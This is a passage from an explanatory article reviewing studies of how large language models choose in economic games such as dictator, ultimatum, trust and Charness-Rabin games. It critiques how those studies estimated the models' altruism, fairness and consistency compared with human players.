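| $0.25 | $6.98 | $12.06 | $1.98 | $32.10 |
| $0.50 | $7.65 | $4.70 | $3.43 | $13.14 |
| $1 | $8.21 | $1.79 | $5.25 | $4.75 |
| $2 | $8.66 | $0.67 | $7.01 | $1.50 |
| $4 | $9.01 | $0.25 | $8.32 | $0.42 |

The difference between GPT-3.5 and people depends heavily on the price of giving. GPT-3.5 keeps about 70 cents less than people when giving is most expensive, and five dollars less when it is cheapest. At a price of 50 cents, it leaves the stranger with almost four times as much as it keeps. No one with Fehr-Schmidt preferences would do that, because falling behind never raises their utility. GPT-3.5's choices at other prices do not produce equality, so its even split at equal prices does not show a taste for equality.

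These amounts are based on pooled estimates, and individual people vary a lot around them. With r held at its pooled value, a person whose self-weight is one standard deviation below the mean keeps 57 percent at equal prices, and a person one standard deviation above keeps 99 percent. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 49 and 57 percent, but a narrow range is unsurprising for repeated runs of one model at a temperature of zero.

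### A rule that also fits meat and tomatoes

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is more other-regarding than people, but the other three tasks cast doubt on this. The researchers fitted formulas with the same two parameters in every task. One of these, a, is the weight on the first good (or, for the risky assets, on the better outcome).

| Task | People, a | People, r | GPT-3.5, a | GPT-3.5, r |
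|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff and stranger's payoff | 0.735 | 0.330 | 0.512 | 0.520 |
| Two risky assets | 0.618 | 0.335 | 0.508 | 0.488 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.513 | 0.981 | 0.504 | 0.466 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.583 | 0.386 | 0.501 | 0.491 |

The human parameters change a lot from task to task, as one would expect if people care about what they are dividing. The model's eight parameters hardly change, and all are close to one half. When a and r are exactly one half, A is 1 and the share kept is p/(1 + p), or M/(M + N). A chooser with these parameters puts points on each side in proportion to what a point returns there. If the returns are 0.8 and 0.2, 80 points go to the first side and 20 to the second.

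The appendix includes a sample reply with this split. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether it would give anything at returns of 0.8 and 0.2, and it kept 80 points and gave away 20. The stated reason was to maximise its own return, but keeping all 100 points would have returned more.

The self-weight of 0.512 may therefore have little to do with concern for strangers. A model that divides points by their rates of return, whatever the points buy, will appear to value itself and another person equally, and will also appear to value meat and tomatoes equally. The social parameters differ slightly from the others, by more than the standard errors would explain, so the description of the task had some effect. The splits are generous whatever produces them, which matters to anyone who lets such a model divide real money. But an estimate of altruism needs to be compared with results from tasks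 that involve no other person, and here the similar results weaken the case that GPT-3.5 is altruistic.

Assigning GPT-3.5 a demographic identity barely changed its pooled self-weight, which stayed between 0.510 and 0.514. Chen and colleagues told it to act as a male or female decision maker, a young child, an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or college education, or an Asian or African American decision maker. They contrast this result with human data, in which such traits often matter, and suggest that aligning models with human ethics may have removed the differences. In their own social task, however, none of the traits they recorded predicted people's self-weights either.

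Instructions about values can have a much larger effect, at least on other models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, an ordinary dictator game with 100 units of money. With no persona, it gave away 46.4 percent on average. With two persona prompts that differed by a single word, it gave away an average of 49.1 percent as a generous decision maker and 22.1 percent as a selfish one.

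### Restated prices and listed options

Chen and colleagues then reworded the prices. Where the main prompt might say that one point returns 0.8 dollars, the reworded one would say that 1.25 points return one dollar. The available splits were the same, but the average consistency score in the social task fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88 of the 100 runs scored below 0.9. That is slightly worse than choosing at random. The correlation between price and amount bought went from negative to 0.267, so GPT-3.5 now tended weakly to buy more of whichever payoff cost more.

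In the other variation, GPT-3.5 had to pick the best of 11 listed splits from the budget, spaced ten points apart. Its social score fell to 0.871, and a third of the runs scored below 0.9. Both changes lowered human scores much less. Averaged over all four tasks, restating the prices lowered the human score by 0.027 and the model's by 0.154. Listing options lowered the human score by 0.009, which could be due to chance, and the model's by 0.147.

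The scores were too low for Chen and colleagues to be confident that any well-behaved utility function explained the choices, so they did not estimate a or r for either variation. The self-weight of 0.512 therefore applies only to one way of stating prices. A human self-weight also depends on the experiment, but people's choices stayed consistent enough to estimate one.

In the sample reply to the restated version, at the same returns of 0.8 and 0.2, GPT-3.5 kept all 100 points. In the listed version, Chen and colleagues asked it to choose between $40 for itself with $10 for the stranger and $72 for itself with $2 for the stranger. It chose the first and cited fairness. The sample replies include complete selfishness, a split by rates of return and a preference for the more equal option, which gives some idea of how much the answers could vary, though each is a single reply.

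Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that GPT-3.5 may choose the midpoint when the wording is unfamiliar because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in training text about dividing things. When given a list of options, it may instead associate the list with "all or nothing" and choose the first or last option.

The midpoint explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model that always allocated 50 points to each person, or always equalised the payoffs, would have a perfect consistency score. Falling back on the midpoint can lower the score only if the model does it in some rounds and follows another rule in the rest. It also matters which midpoint is meant, because an equal division of points would have produced a correlation of −1 between price and amount bought, far from what Chen and colleagues found.

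Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have divided its points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt. In the original wording those numbers are the returns, and this rule produces the pattern in the main runs. When the restated wording instead gives the points needed to buy a dollar, the same rule equalises the payoffs at every price, so the amounts bought would no longer respond to price. This fits the near-zero correlations in the risk and time tasks (−0.053 and −0.116). Some inconsistency would still need another explanation, and these averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

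### Consistency tests on later models

Newer models handle listed options better. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the social and risk tasks with two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the main version, they asked the 25 questions one at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in view. In other versions, they put all 25 questions in one prompt or offered 21 listed options per question. The table shows average consistency scores in the social task.

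| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The large models were close to perfect in every version. The small ones became much less consistent when they had to answer everything at once, and Llama-3.1-8B fell almost to the level of random choice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt leaves less room to work through the problems in sequence. They do not list restated prices among their variations. That change lowered GPT-3.5's social score the most, so the improvement may not extend to it.

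Wang and colleagues were interested in consistency here, and a score near 1 is compatible with any self-weight. They also had GPT-4o play an ordinary dictator game, and it gave away exactly half in all 100 runs. That fits a self-weight of one half, but a single price isn't enough to estimate r or to show whether GPT-4o also divides points by their rates of return.

Personas changed what the models chose in other games but had no significant effect on any of these scores. However, Andrews cites work by Wen (2025) in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made a model's choices substantially less consistent with GARP.

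*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) sets a much harder test by applying the same axiom to moral opinions. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 5, with five statements, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives. After one free answer, each model went through 160 rounds in which it could choose only from a restricted set of answers.

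The restrictions work like budgets. In one kind of round, twice the answer to the first statement plus the other four answers has to equal 12, so agreeing one point more with the first statement means agreeing two points less, in total, with the others. Other rounds give a different statement the larger weight, or count points down from full agreement instead of up from zero. Counting down is necessary because a respondent has an ideal answer to a moral question, rather than wanting as much agreement as possible, as someone might with money. In each round, the model picked one of 100 randomly drawn answer sets that met the restriction.

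A model's preferred answer may be missing from the randomly drawn list, which can force contradictions. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency score with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of the simulated choosers matched or beat its score. Seven models passed, with scores between 0.333 and 0.417. Two of them, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, also passed at the 1 percent level.

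Seven is more than the two or so that would pass by luck among 39 models, but five models, including a version of GPT-4, scored below at least 95 percent of the random choosers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did no better than chance, and 64 percent of the random choosers exceeded GPT-3.5's score of 0.267. Both models are almost perfectly consistent when they divide money between two people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes results of this kind as sensitive to the prompt, model, version and domain, and advises against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function. The gap between Seror's results and those for money supports that advice, though some of the gap may come from the format. Several models chose "Option 1" in round after round, which suggests that they could not handle a list of 100 options.

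For each of the seven models that passed, Seror also fitted a utility function that penalises the squared distance from an ideal answer to each statement. The ideal answers all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral point of 2.5, which Seror interprets as uniform and moderate views. But random choices from these lists would also average out near 2.5, because the restrictions pull toward agreement about as often as toward disagreement. A neutral estimate is therefore weak evidence of a neutral view for models that barely beat random choosers. Seror treats the fits as preliminary, since none of the models was consistent enough to guarantee that a utility function exists.

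Seror's preferred comparison does not use a fitted function. He drew 20 answers from each of the seven models, sorted the models into groups whose combined answers were reasonably free of contradictions, and repeated this 500 times. Depending on the pair, two models landed in the same group in 24 to 48 percent of the draws. Seror interprets this as a shared moral core with real differences between models, and suspects that the core comes from similar training data. It is hard to tell whether this is a lot of agreement or very little without the same figure for people or for random choosers.

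## ChatGPT and 88,595 human players: the weight on a partner's payoff

Chen and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's self-weight from a single game played at many prices. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, instead used several games, each with fixed payoffs. They estimated a payoff weight b of 0.5 for two versions of ChatGPT and 0.6 for people, and concluded that the models act as if maximising the average of the two players' payoffs. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2024, and *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) reuses its games, copying their descriptions word for word.

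### The games and the players

The human data come from MobLab's classroom platform, where 88,595 people in 59 countries played at least one of the games between 2015 and 2023. Most were college or high school students, and about six in ten game sessions took place in the United States. Students tend to give less than other adults, so this pool probably makes a generous model look more unusual than a broader sample would.

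Mei and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they call ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3. Each model played each role for imaginary money in 30 separate sessions, or more in two of the games. Both models ran at a temperature of 1 with the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.

Two of the six games are the dictator and ultimatum games, with $100 to divide. The ultimatum responder names the smallest offer it would accept. The other four work as follows:

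- In the trust game, an investor with $100 sends any part of it to a banker. The amount sent triples, and the banker returns as much or as little as it likes.
- In the public goods game, four players have $20 each and decide how much to contribute to a common project. Every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each of the four.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, played for five rounds, two players each get $400 if both cooperate and $300 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the other gets nothing.
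- In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. There is no partner, so this game has no role in estimating b.

The table gives average choices. The figures for the trust and public goods games follow from the average payoffs that Mei and colleagues report.

| Choice | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
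|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift, out of $100 | $25.68 | $50.00 | $35.17 |
| Investor's stake, out of $100 | $43.68 | $46.07 | $36.34 |
| Banker's return, out of $150 | $59.21 | $89.17 | $112.50 |
| Contribution to the public good, out of $20 | $9.04 | $10.34 | $11.18 |
| Cooperates in first round of prisoner's dilemma | 45.1% | 91.7% | 76.7% |

In every session, GPT-4 gave exactly half as dictator and offered exactly half as ultimatum proposer. Its answers varied more as responder. It most often said it would accept $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would, but it also often demanded $50. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 tended to cooperate first. In every session where it did so and its partner defected, it defected in the next round. In many of these sessions, it later went back to cooperating even though the partner kept defecting.

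The models are more generous than the students in most roles, but GPT-4 invests barely more than people do, and GPT-3.5 invests less.

GPT-4 also strongly tends to choose the middle of the range. It gives $50 of $100, offers $50 of $100, and usually invests $50 of $100 and contributes $10 of $20. In the bomb risk game it most often opens 50 of the 100 boxes. Opening 50 maximises expected earnings, but a model that chose the middle of any range would also open 50. The prisoner's dilemma has no middle option, so GPT-4's cooperation there is better evidence than its even splits that it puts weight on its partner's payoff.

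### From choices to a value of b

For each possible b, the estimation measures how much utility a player gives up by not choosing the best action. The prisoner's dilemma is a convenient example because it has only two actions.

The first step is to calculate the average payoffs from each action against a randomly drawn human partner. Since 45.12 percent of people cooperate, a player who cooperates can expect 0.4512 × $400, or about $180, and the partner can expect $565. A player who defects can expect $480, and the partner $165.

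The next step is to pick a value of b and score both actions. At b = 0.5, cooperating scores 373 and defecting scores 323, so a player with this b should cooperate. Defecting falls short of the best score by 13.4 percent, which is 0.018 when squared. The error is the average of these squared shortfalls over all of a player's choices. It is about 0.010 for people, more than half of whom defected, and 0.0015 for GPT-4.

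At b = 1, defecting is best. Cooperating falls 62 percent short of the best payoff, a squared error of 0.39. The squared error averages 0.18 for people and 0.36 for GPT-4, because GPT-4 cooperated more often.

For an action k, with U_b(k) its score and U_b* the best score available, the formula is:

error at b = average over choices of (1 − U_b(k) / U_b*)²

Mei and colleagues computed this for b from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, averaged the errors over the games, and chose the b with the lowest average.

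| Average error at | b = 0 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.7 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The headline difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is small. To two decimals, each model's error is the same at both values, and the human error differs by only 0.01. The contrast is clearer at the ends of the curves, where the models come much closer than people to the best available score when only the partner's payoff counts (b = 0), but do somewhat worse than people when only their own payoff counts (b = 1).

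### Games in which b = 0.5 fits everyone

With b = 0.5, every split of the $100 gives the dictator a score of 50, so every split is a best response. The table shows the error for four dictators who each give the same amount every time.

| Gift | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| $50 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.250 |
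| $100 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 1.000 |

Every choice in the dictator game, from keeping everything to giving it all away, fits b = 0.5 perfectly, so no set of dictator choices could be evidence against that value. The same is true of the banker's choices in the trust game, because the banker only divides money that is already there.

The public goods game also has this problem, though less obviously. Contributing a dollar costs the player 50 cents, net of the share they get back, and gives each of the other three players 50 cents. The utility function counts only one partner, so at b = 0.5 the cost and the benefit cancel and every contribution gives the same utility. The published errors at b = 0.5 are 0.00 for people and for both models in all three of these roles.

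Three of the seven roles with a partner favour b = 0.5 whoever is playing. They pull the overall estimate toward 0.5, because any giving adds to the error at higher values of b. A simple average of the published errors over the other four roles is lowest at 0.6 for GPT-3.5, about equal at 0.5 and 0.6 for GPT-4, and equal at 0.6 and 0.7 for people. The ordering still holds, but only narrowly, and the published errors are too coarse to show how big the gap is.

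For the ultimatum game, Mei and colleagues report a best fit of b = 1, which would mean that both the models and the people were purely selfish. This is reasonable for the proposer, because the human players rejected low offers so often that offering half was close to the most profitable choice. It earned GPT-4 an average of $46, compared with $34 for human proposers. An offer of $50 is therefore evidence of b = 0.5 in the dictator game but is consistent with b = 1 in the ultimatum game.

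For the responder, b = 1 is misleading because it makes someone who gives up money to punish a mean proposer look selfish. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a player with any b between 0 and 1 should accept every positive offer. The formula doesn't account for envy or retaliation, so it can't explain a demand for $50. It fits the demand least badly at b = 1 because rejecting a low offer costs the responder little and the proposer a lot, and b = 1 gives the proposer's loss no weight.

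The claim that the models maximise the total payoff is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's choices in games where the total can change. In the trust game, each dollar invested adds two dollars to the total, so an investor with b = 0.5 should send all $100. GPT-4 usually sent $50, which produced a total of $200 instead of the possible $300. In the public goods game, contributing all $20 would maximise the group's total, but GPT-4 contributed about half. Among the games where generosity raises the total but lowers the player's own payoff, GPT-4 chose the larger total most of the time only in the prisoner's dilemma.

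### What the curved utility function adds

Mei and colleagues recognised that the linear formula ignores how a fixed total is divided, and repeated the analysis with a CES utility function whose curvature r is one half. At b = 0.5, an equal split of $100 still scores 50, but keeping everything scores only 25. The selfish dictator's error rises from zero to 0.25, and the equal split becomes the only best choice.

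This version can explain GPT-4's dictator choices and distinguish them from people's. In the dictator game, GPT-4's error is zero at b = 0.5, while the human error is now 0.08 at that value and lowest at 0.7. But averaged over all the games, b = 0.6 still fits people best, and GPT-4's error is the same to two decimals at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

The supporting information also includes estimates of b for each role from a logit random-utility model. The table gives the estimates for both formulas.

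| Role | People, linear | GPT-4, linear | GPT-3.5, linear | People, CES | GPT-4, CES | GPT-3.5, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.658 | 0.500 | 0.582 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ultimatum responder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trust investor | 0.535 | 0.532 | 0.535 | 0.570 | 0.566 | 0.569 |
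| Trust banker | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.300 |
| Public goods | 0.526 | 0.491 | 0.468 | 0.518 | 0.475 | 0.448 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.572 | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.563 | 0.560 | 0.561 |

The linear estimates for people and models look almost identical because of the method. Mei and colleagues measured money in dollars and fixed the precision γ at 1 instead of estimating it, so an advantage of a few dollars makes an action nearly certain.

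In the prisoner's dilemma, the utility of cooperating exceeds that of defecting by 400 − 700b. The model predicts almost no cooperation at b = 0.58 and almost total cooperation at b = 0.56, so any mixture of the two choices gives an estimate near 4/7, or 0.571. People cooperated 45 percent of the time and GPT-4 92 percent, but their estimates, 0.572 and 0.568, differ by only 0.004.

The linear estimate for the dictator game is b = 0.5, a value at which all gifts have the same utility. The fitted model therefore predicts that GPT-4 will give $3, $50 or $97 with equal probability, but GPT-4 gave $50 every time. The estimate depends only on the average gift, so a dictator who gave nothing half the time and everything the other half would also get 0.5.

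The CES estimates are more useful here. With r at one half, the self-weight of 0.658 for people implies keeping $79 of $100, the 0.582 for GPT-3.5 implies $66, and the 0.5 for GPT-4 implies $50. These amounts are close to what each actually kept. Chen and colleagues' pooled parameters imply similar behaviour for people, who would keep 82 percent at equal prices, but imply that GPT-3.5 would keep only 52 percent. Both studies used GPT-3.5, so its generosity evidently depends a good deal on the task and the settings.

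The size of the CES gap still depends on the choice of r, because self-weight and curvature can't be estimated separately from a single price of giving. Someone who keeps $74 of $100, the human average, has a self-weight of 0.63 if r is 0.5, 0.74 if r is 0 and 0.89 if r is −1. Someone who splits evenly has a self-weight of 0.5 at all three values. The same choices could therefore put the difference between GPT-4 and the average student at 0.13 or at 0.39, depending on r.

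The CES estimates for the banker are below one half, which means more weight on the investor's payoff than on the banker's own. If the investor sends $50 and keeps $50, the banker receives $150 and can equalise the payoffs by returning $50. GPT-4 most often returned $100, the original $50 plus half of the $100 profit, which left it with $50 and the investor with $150. A strong dislike of unequal payoffs would not produce that choice. GPT-4 seems to have divided the profit evenly without counting the $50 the investor had kept.

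### A Turing test that rewards the most common choice

Mei and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one choice at random from a model and one from the human players. The choice that was more common among people won, and equally common choices tied. Across 10,000 draws per game, GPT-4 won 45.2 percent of comparisons on average and lost 31.3 percent, while GPT-3.5 won 30.0 percent and lost 45.3 percent.

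A player can do well on this test without behaving like a population of people. In the dictator game, GPT-4 always gave $50, which won 45.6 percent of comparisons, tied 20.6 percent and lost 33.9 percent. A gift of $50 can lose only to a more common gift, and the percentages allow only one such gift, almost certainly $0. If so, a program that always kept the whole $100 would never lose, and would count as more typically human than GPT-4 or any real sample of people. GPT-3.5 lost 75.4 percent of its comparisons in this game, although its average gift was closer to the human average than GPT-4's was.

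A footnote in the paper acknowledges that a model that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every time, but an interrogator who knew how the model behaved would always identify it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives the same warning and adds that real mimicry may also require reproducing the differences among people, though repeated runs of one chatbot show only variation within a model. The test is best read as measuring whether a model's typical choice is also a common human choice.

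### Five families of chatbots

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 17 models from five companies play the same games and collected 50 valid answers per game from each model. Their main results cover the five flagship models of mid-2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2.

Most of these models also split the money evenly as dictator and proposer. GPT-4o did so too, but it opened only 14 boxes on average in the bomb risk game, so a habit of choosing the middle doesn't explain all its choices. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, Llama, Claude and Mistral cooperated every time, while GPT-4o cooperated 94 percent of the time and Gemini 60 percent.

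Xie and colleagues again found a best b of 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.6 for people. In the linear formula, b = 0.5 means indifference to how a fixed sum is divided, though they interpret the result as a stronger emphasis on fairness. Because the method is the same as in the earlier study, the same three roles favour 0.5. The errors at 0.5 and 0.6 again differ by no more than 0.01 for all five models, and with the CES function Llama's reported error is slightly lower at 0.6.

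Some of the supporting results also look like copying errors. The linear error curves for the ultimatum responder are identical to those for the proposer, and the chatbots' CES estimates for the dictator and proposer roles are identical to the linear ones, including the confidence intervals. The raw choices are more reliable than these estimates.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the outlier. As dictator it often split the money evenly, but as ultimatum proposer it offered $90 to $99 of the $100 in many sessions, when nearly any human responder would have accepted much less. In the public goods game it was less generous than people, with a linear estimate of b of 0.606, compared with 0.526 for people. These differences between games are lost when b is averaged over them.

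Xie and colleagues tried to measure how much the apparent preferences vary between games by comparing each game's error curve. On this measure, where lower is more consistent, Mistral scored 0.108, slightly better than the human pool's 0.114. Claude was the least consistent flagship model, at 0.143. But the curves differ partly because the games differ, so even a player with perfectly stable preferences would show some inconsistency.

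Besides the Turing test, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the choices in one distribution would have to move to match another. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate in the Turing test, 46.4 percent, but its choices were farther from the human distribution than those of three of the other four flagship models. An old version of GPT-3.5 was the closest of all 17 models, probably because its answers were more varied.

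### Four models in 2025, and the effect of the prompt

Wang and colleagues used the same human data in the second part of their 2025 study. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B play the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games 100 times in each role. They compared choices directly instead of estimating b, which avoids the problems above.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people did in the dictator game, and GPT-4o always gave half. But only Qwen offered more than people did as proposer in the ultimatum game. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would, and GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people did and Qwen contributed less.

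The smaller models' choices varied more. The average standard deviation, as a share of the available range, was 0.218 for Llama and 0.110 for Qwen, compared with 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. Llama's spread was close to the human figure of 0.231, but the model failed the Turing test in two of the five roles, which again shows that the test depends little on variety.

All of these results depend on the prompt, although GPT-4's even split was hard to change. As dictator, GPT-3.5 gave $35 on average, but $46 when asked to explain its decision and $42 when a game host was watching. Mei and colleagues found that neither change affected GPT-4's gift, nor did assigning it an occupation. As ultimatum responder, however, GPT-4 mostly accepted $1 when told to act as a mathematician and mostly demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. More explicit prompts about character can set the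 gift itself. *AI Behavioral Science*, a set of lecture slides by Mei, Xie and colleagues, lists system prompts for dictators who share 30, 50 or 70 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested such effects more systematically, with 14 personas for each model and role. The persona significantly changed the choices in 100 of 280 comparisons. Occupations changed them more often than traits such as age and gender did, and the ultimatum responder's choices were the easiest to change. The answer format mattered at least as much. When the models had to pick from 21 listed options instead of naming any amount, their choices changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role.

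## Charness-Rabin choices between efficient and equal payoffs

In Charness and Rabin's games, the chooser picks between two preset splits whose totals usually differ, so the choice can show whether someone would still prefer equality if it made the total smaller. A dictator game with a fixed sum can't show this, because the total is the same whatever the split.

### Six choices between two splits

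In one of these games, Barc2, the chooser either gives both players 400 units or takes 375 and gives the other player 750. A chooser with a σ above 0.067 picks the unequal split, which has the larger total, but 52 percent of people chose 400 each.

Each of the other five dictator games that Horton and colleagues later gave to chat models has a similar switching point, found by setting the scores of the two splits equal. The table lists the chooser's payoff first in each split.

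| Game | Option 1 | Option 2 | People choosing option 1 | Formula favours option 2 if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 52% | σ > 0.067 |
| Berk29 | 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 31% | σ > 0 |
| Berk23 | 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 100% | σ < −0.33 |
| Barc8 | 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 67% | 3ρ + 2σ > 1 |
| Berk15 | 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 27% | ρ > 0.2 |
| Berk26 | 800, 0 | 400, 400 | 78% | ρ > 0.5 |

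(Horton and colleagues print 68 percent for Berk29, but this seems to be the share of people who chose option 2.)

Only the first three games set efficiency against equality. In Barc8 and Berk15, option 2 has both the larger total and the smaller gap, so self-interest conflicts with both efficiency and equality. In Berk26, both options add up to 800, so they are equally efficient.

Barc2 has its own complication, because a selfish chooser would also pick 400 each. Berk29 is the cleanest test, since the chooser gets 400 either way and decides only whether the other player gets 350 more. Most people gave the other player the extra 350, which someone with Fehr-Schmidt preferences and any envy would not do.

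### Four models with and without personas

Horton and colleagues gave these games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. Each model played each game 100 times at a temperature of 1, first with only a description of the game and then with each of three personas.

Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from people. They also differed from one another, although each was consistent across its own runs. Horton and colleagues describe Llama as seemingly more selfish and the other three as more efficiency-minded.

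Choosers who fit these labels would differ from people in different games. One who cared only about the total payoff would take option 2 in Barc8, where two thirds of people kept the 600, and would give up the 25 units in Barc2, as about half of people did. A purely selfish chooser would differ from people most in Berk15, keeping 700 when nearly three quarters of people chose 600 each. Both choosers would take the 200 in Berk23, as everyone in the human sample did.

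Horton and colleagues think the original experiment is almost certainly in the training data of all four models. The models still didn't reproduce its results, so memorisation can't be the main explanation of their choices.

Each of the three personas was a single sentence. One was "You only care about the total payoff of both players", and the other two were instructions to care only about fairness between players or only about one's own payoff. With a few exceptions, all four models followed their personas. GPT-4o with the efficiency persona took option 2 in every game except Berk23, where option 2 leaves both players with nothing. In Berk26, where both options have the same total, it always chose the equal split of 400 each.

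The exceptions that Horton and colleagues mention are DeepSeek and Llama in Berk23. When told to care only about fairness, both models chose payoffs of 200 and 800 over nothing for both players. Whether they failed to follow the persona is debatable, because the prompt said "fairness", and many people who care about fairness would not destroy 1,000 units to eliminate a gap in payoffs.

The persona results show that the models can tell which option is efficient, equal or selfish, so their choices without a persona probably don't come from misreading the payoffs. But because the models can play all three types on request, there is little reason to treat any one type as a model's fixed preference. Manning and Horton use this flexibility in *General Social Agents* (2025), where they tune mixtures of personas to match human choices.

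### GPT-4's weights when ahead and behind

Horton and colleagues compared choices without fitting ρ and σ to them. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, fitted both to GPT-4's choices in 22 games. Five were dictator games, and in the other 17, another player had moved first. Leng and Yuan told GPT-4 to imagine being a participant in a lab experiment and to reason step by step before answering. They set the temperature to zero and, judging by the percentages they report, probably ran each game 15 times.

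GPT-4's fitted ρ, the weight a player puts on the other player's payoff when ahead, is 0.370, compared with 0.423 for Charness and Rabin's subjects. Its fitted σ, the weight when behind, is −0.077, compared with −0.014 for the subjects. When ahead, GPT-4 would therefore pay up to 59 cents to give the other player a dollar, while the subjects would pay up to 73 cents. When behind, GPT-4 would pay up to 7 cents to take a dollar from the other player, while the subjects would pay up to about 1 cent.

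Leng and Yuan write that GPT-4 shows both more charity and more envy than people, but their figures show less charity. They also print the precision γ as −0.018, which would mean that GPT-4 favoured the option with lower utility. The minus sign is presumably a mistake.

A bigger problem is that the fitted weights don't describe GPT-4's choices in the dictator games. The table compares those choices with Charness and Rabin's results.

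| Choice (chooser's payoff first) | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 over 400, 750 | 31% | 13% |
| 400, 400 over 375, 750 | 52% | 93% |
| 600, 300 over 500, 700 | 67% | 80% |
| 700, 200 over 600, 600 | 27% | 20% |
| 800, 0 over 400, 400 | 78% | 13% |

With a ρ of 0.370, keeping all 800 units has a utility of 504, and sharing them equally has a utility of 400. At a precision of 0.018, GPT-4 should then keep the 800 units about 87 percent of the time, but it did so in only 13 percent of runs. The negative σ also implies that GPT-4 should usually refuse to give the other player 350 units even when doing so costs it nothing, but it usually gave them.

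No single pair of weights fits all five rows well. The first two rows suggest a σ between 0 and 0.067, because GPT-4 let the other player have 350 more when this didn't reduce its own payoff, but not when it reduced it by 25. The last row requires a ρ above 0.5. But with weights in these ranges, GPT-4 should also have given up 100 units to raise the other player from 300 to 700, and it mostly didn't.

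A simpler rule describes GPT-4's choices better. GPT-4 usually chose an exactly equal split when one was available, unless the other player could get more without reducing GPT-4's own payoff. When neither option was equal, it usually kept the larger payoff for itself. The equal splits resemble those Mei and colleagues found in GPT-4's dictator choices. The rule also explains the largest difference from people, in the last row, where GPT-4 gave up 400 units for an equal split and most people did not.

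### Kindness, punishment and group membership

The fitted weights differ so much from the dictator choices because the estimates appear to pool all 22 games, and GPT-4 was much less generous when another player had moved first. In the games with a kind first move, the other player has passed up an option that would have left GPT-4 with little or nothing, while in the games with an unkind first move, the rejected option was usually better for GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4 took the less generous option in three choices that appear in all three settings.

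| GPT-4's choice | No first move | After a kind move | After an unkind move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the other player a free 350 | 13% | 53% | 67% |
| Refuses to give up 25 so the other gets 350 more | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps 800 instead of sharing it equally | 13% | 80% | 93% |

Leng and Yuan conclude that GPT-4 punishes unkindness more reliably than it rewards kindness. The lack of reward is clear. After a kind move, 94 percent of Charness and Rabin's subjects gave the other player the free 350 units, but GPT-4 did so in fewer than half of its runs. (Leng and Yuan's table implies 47 percent, while their text says about 20.)

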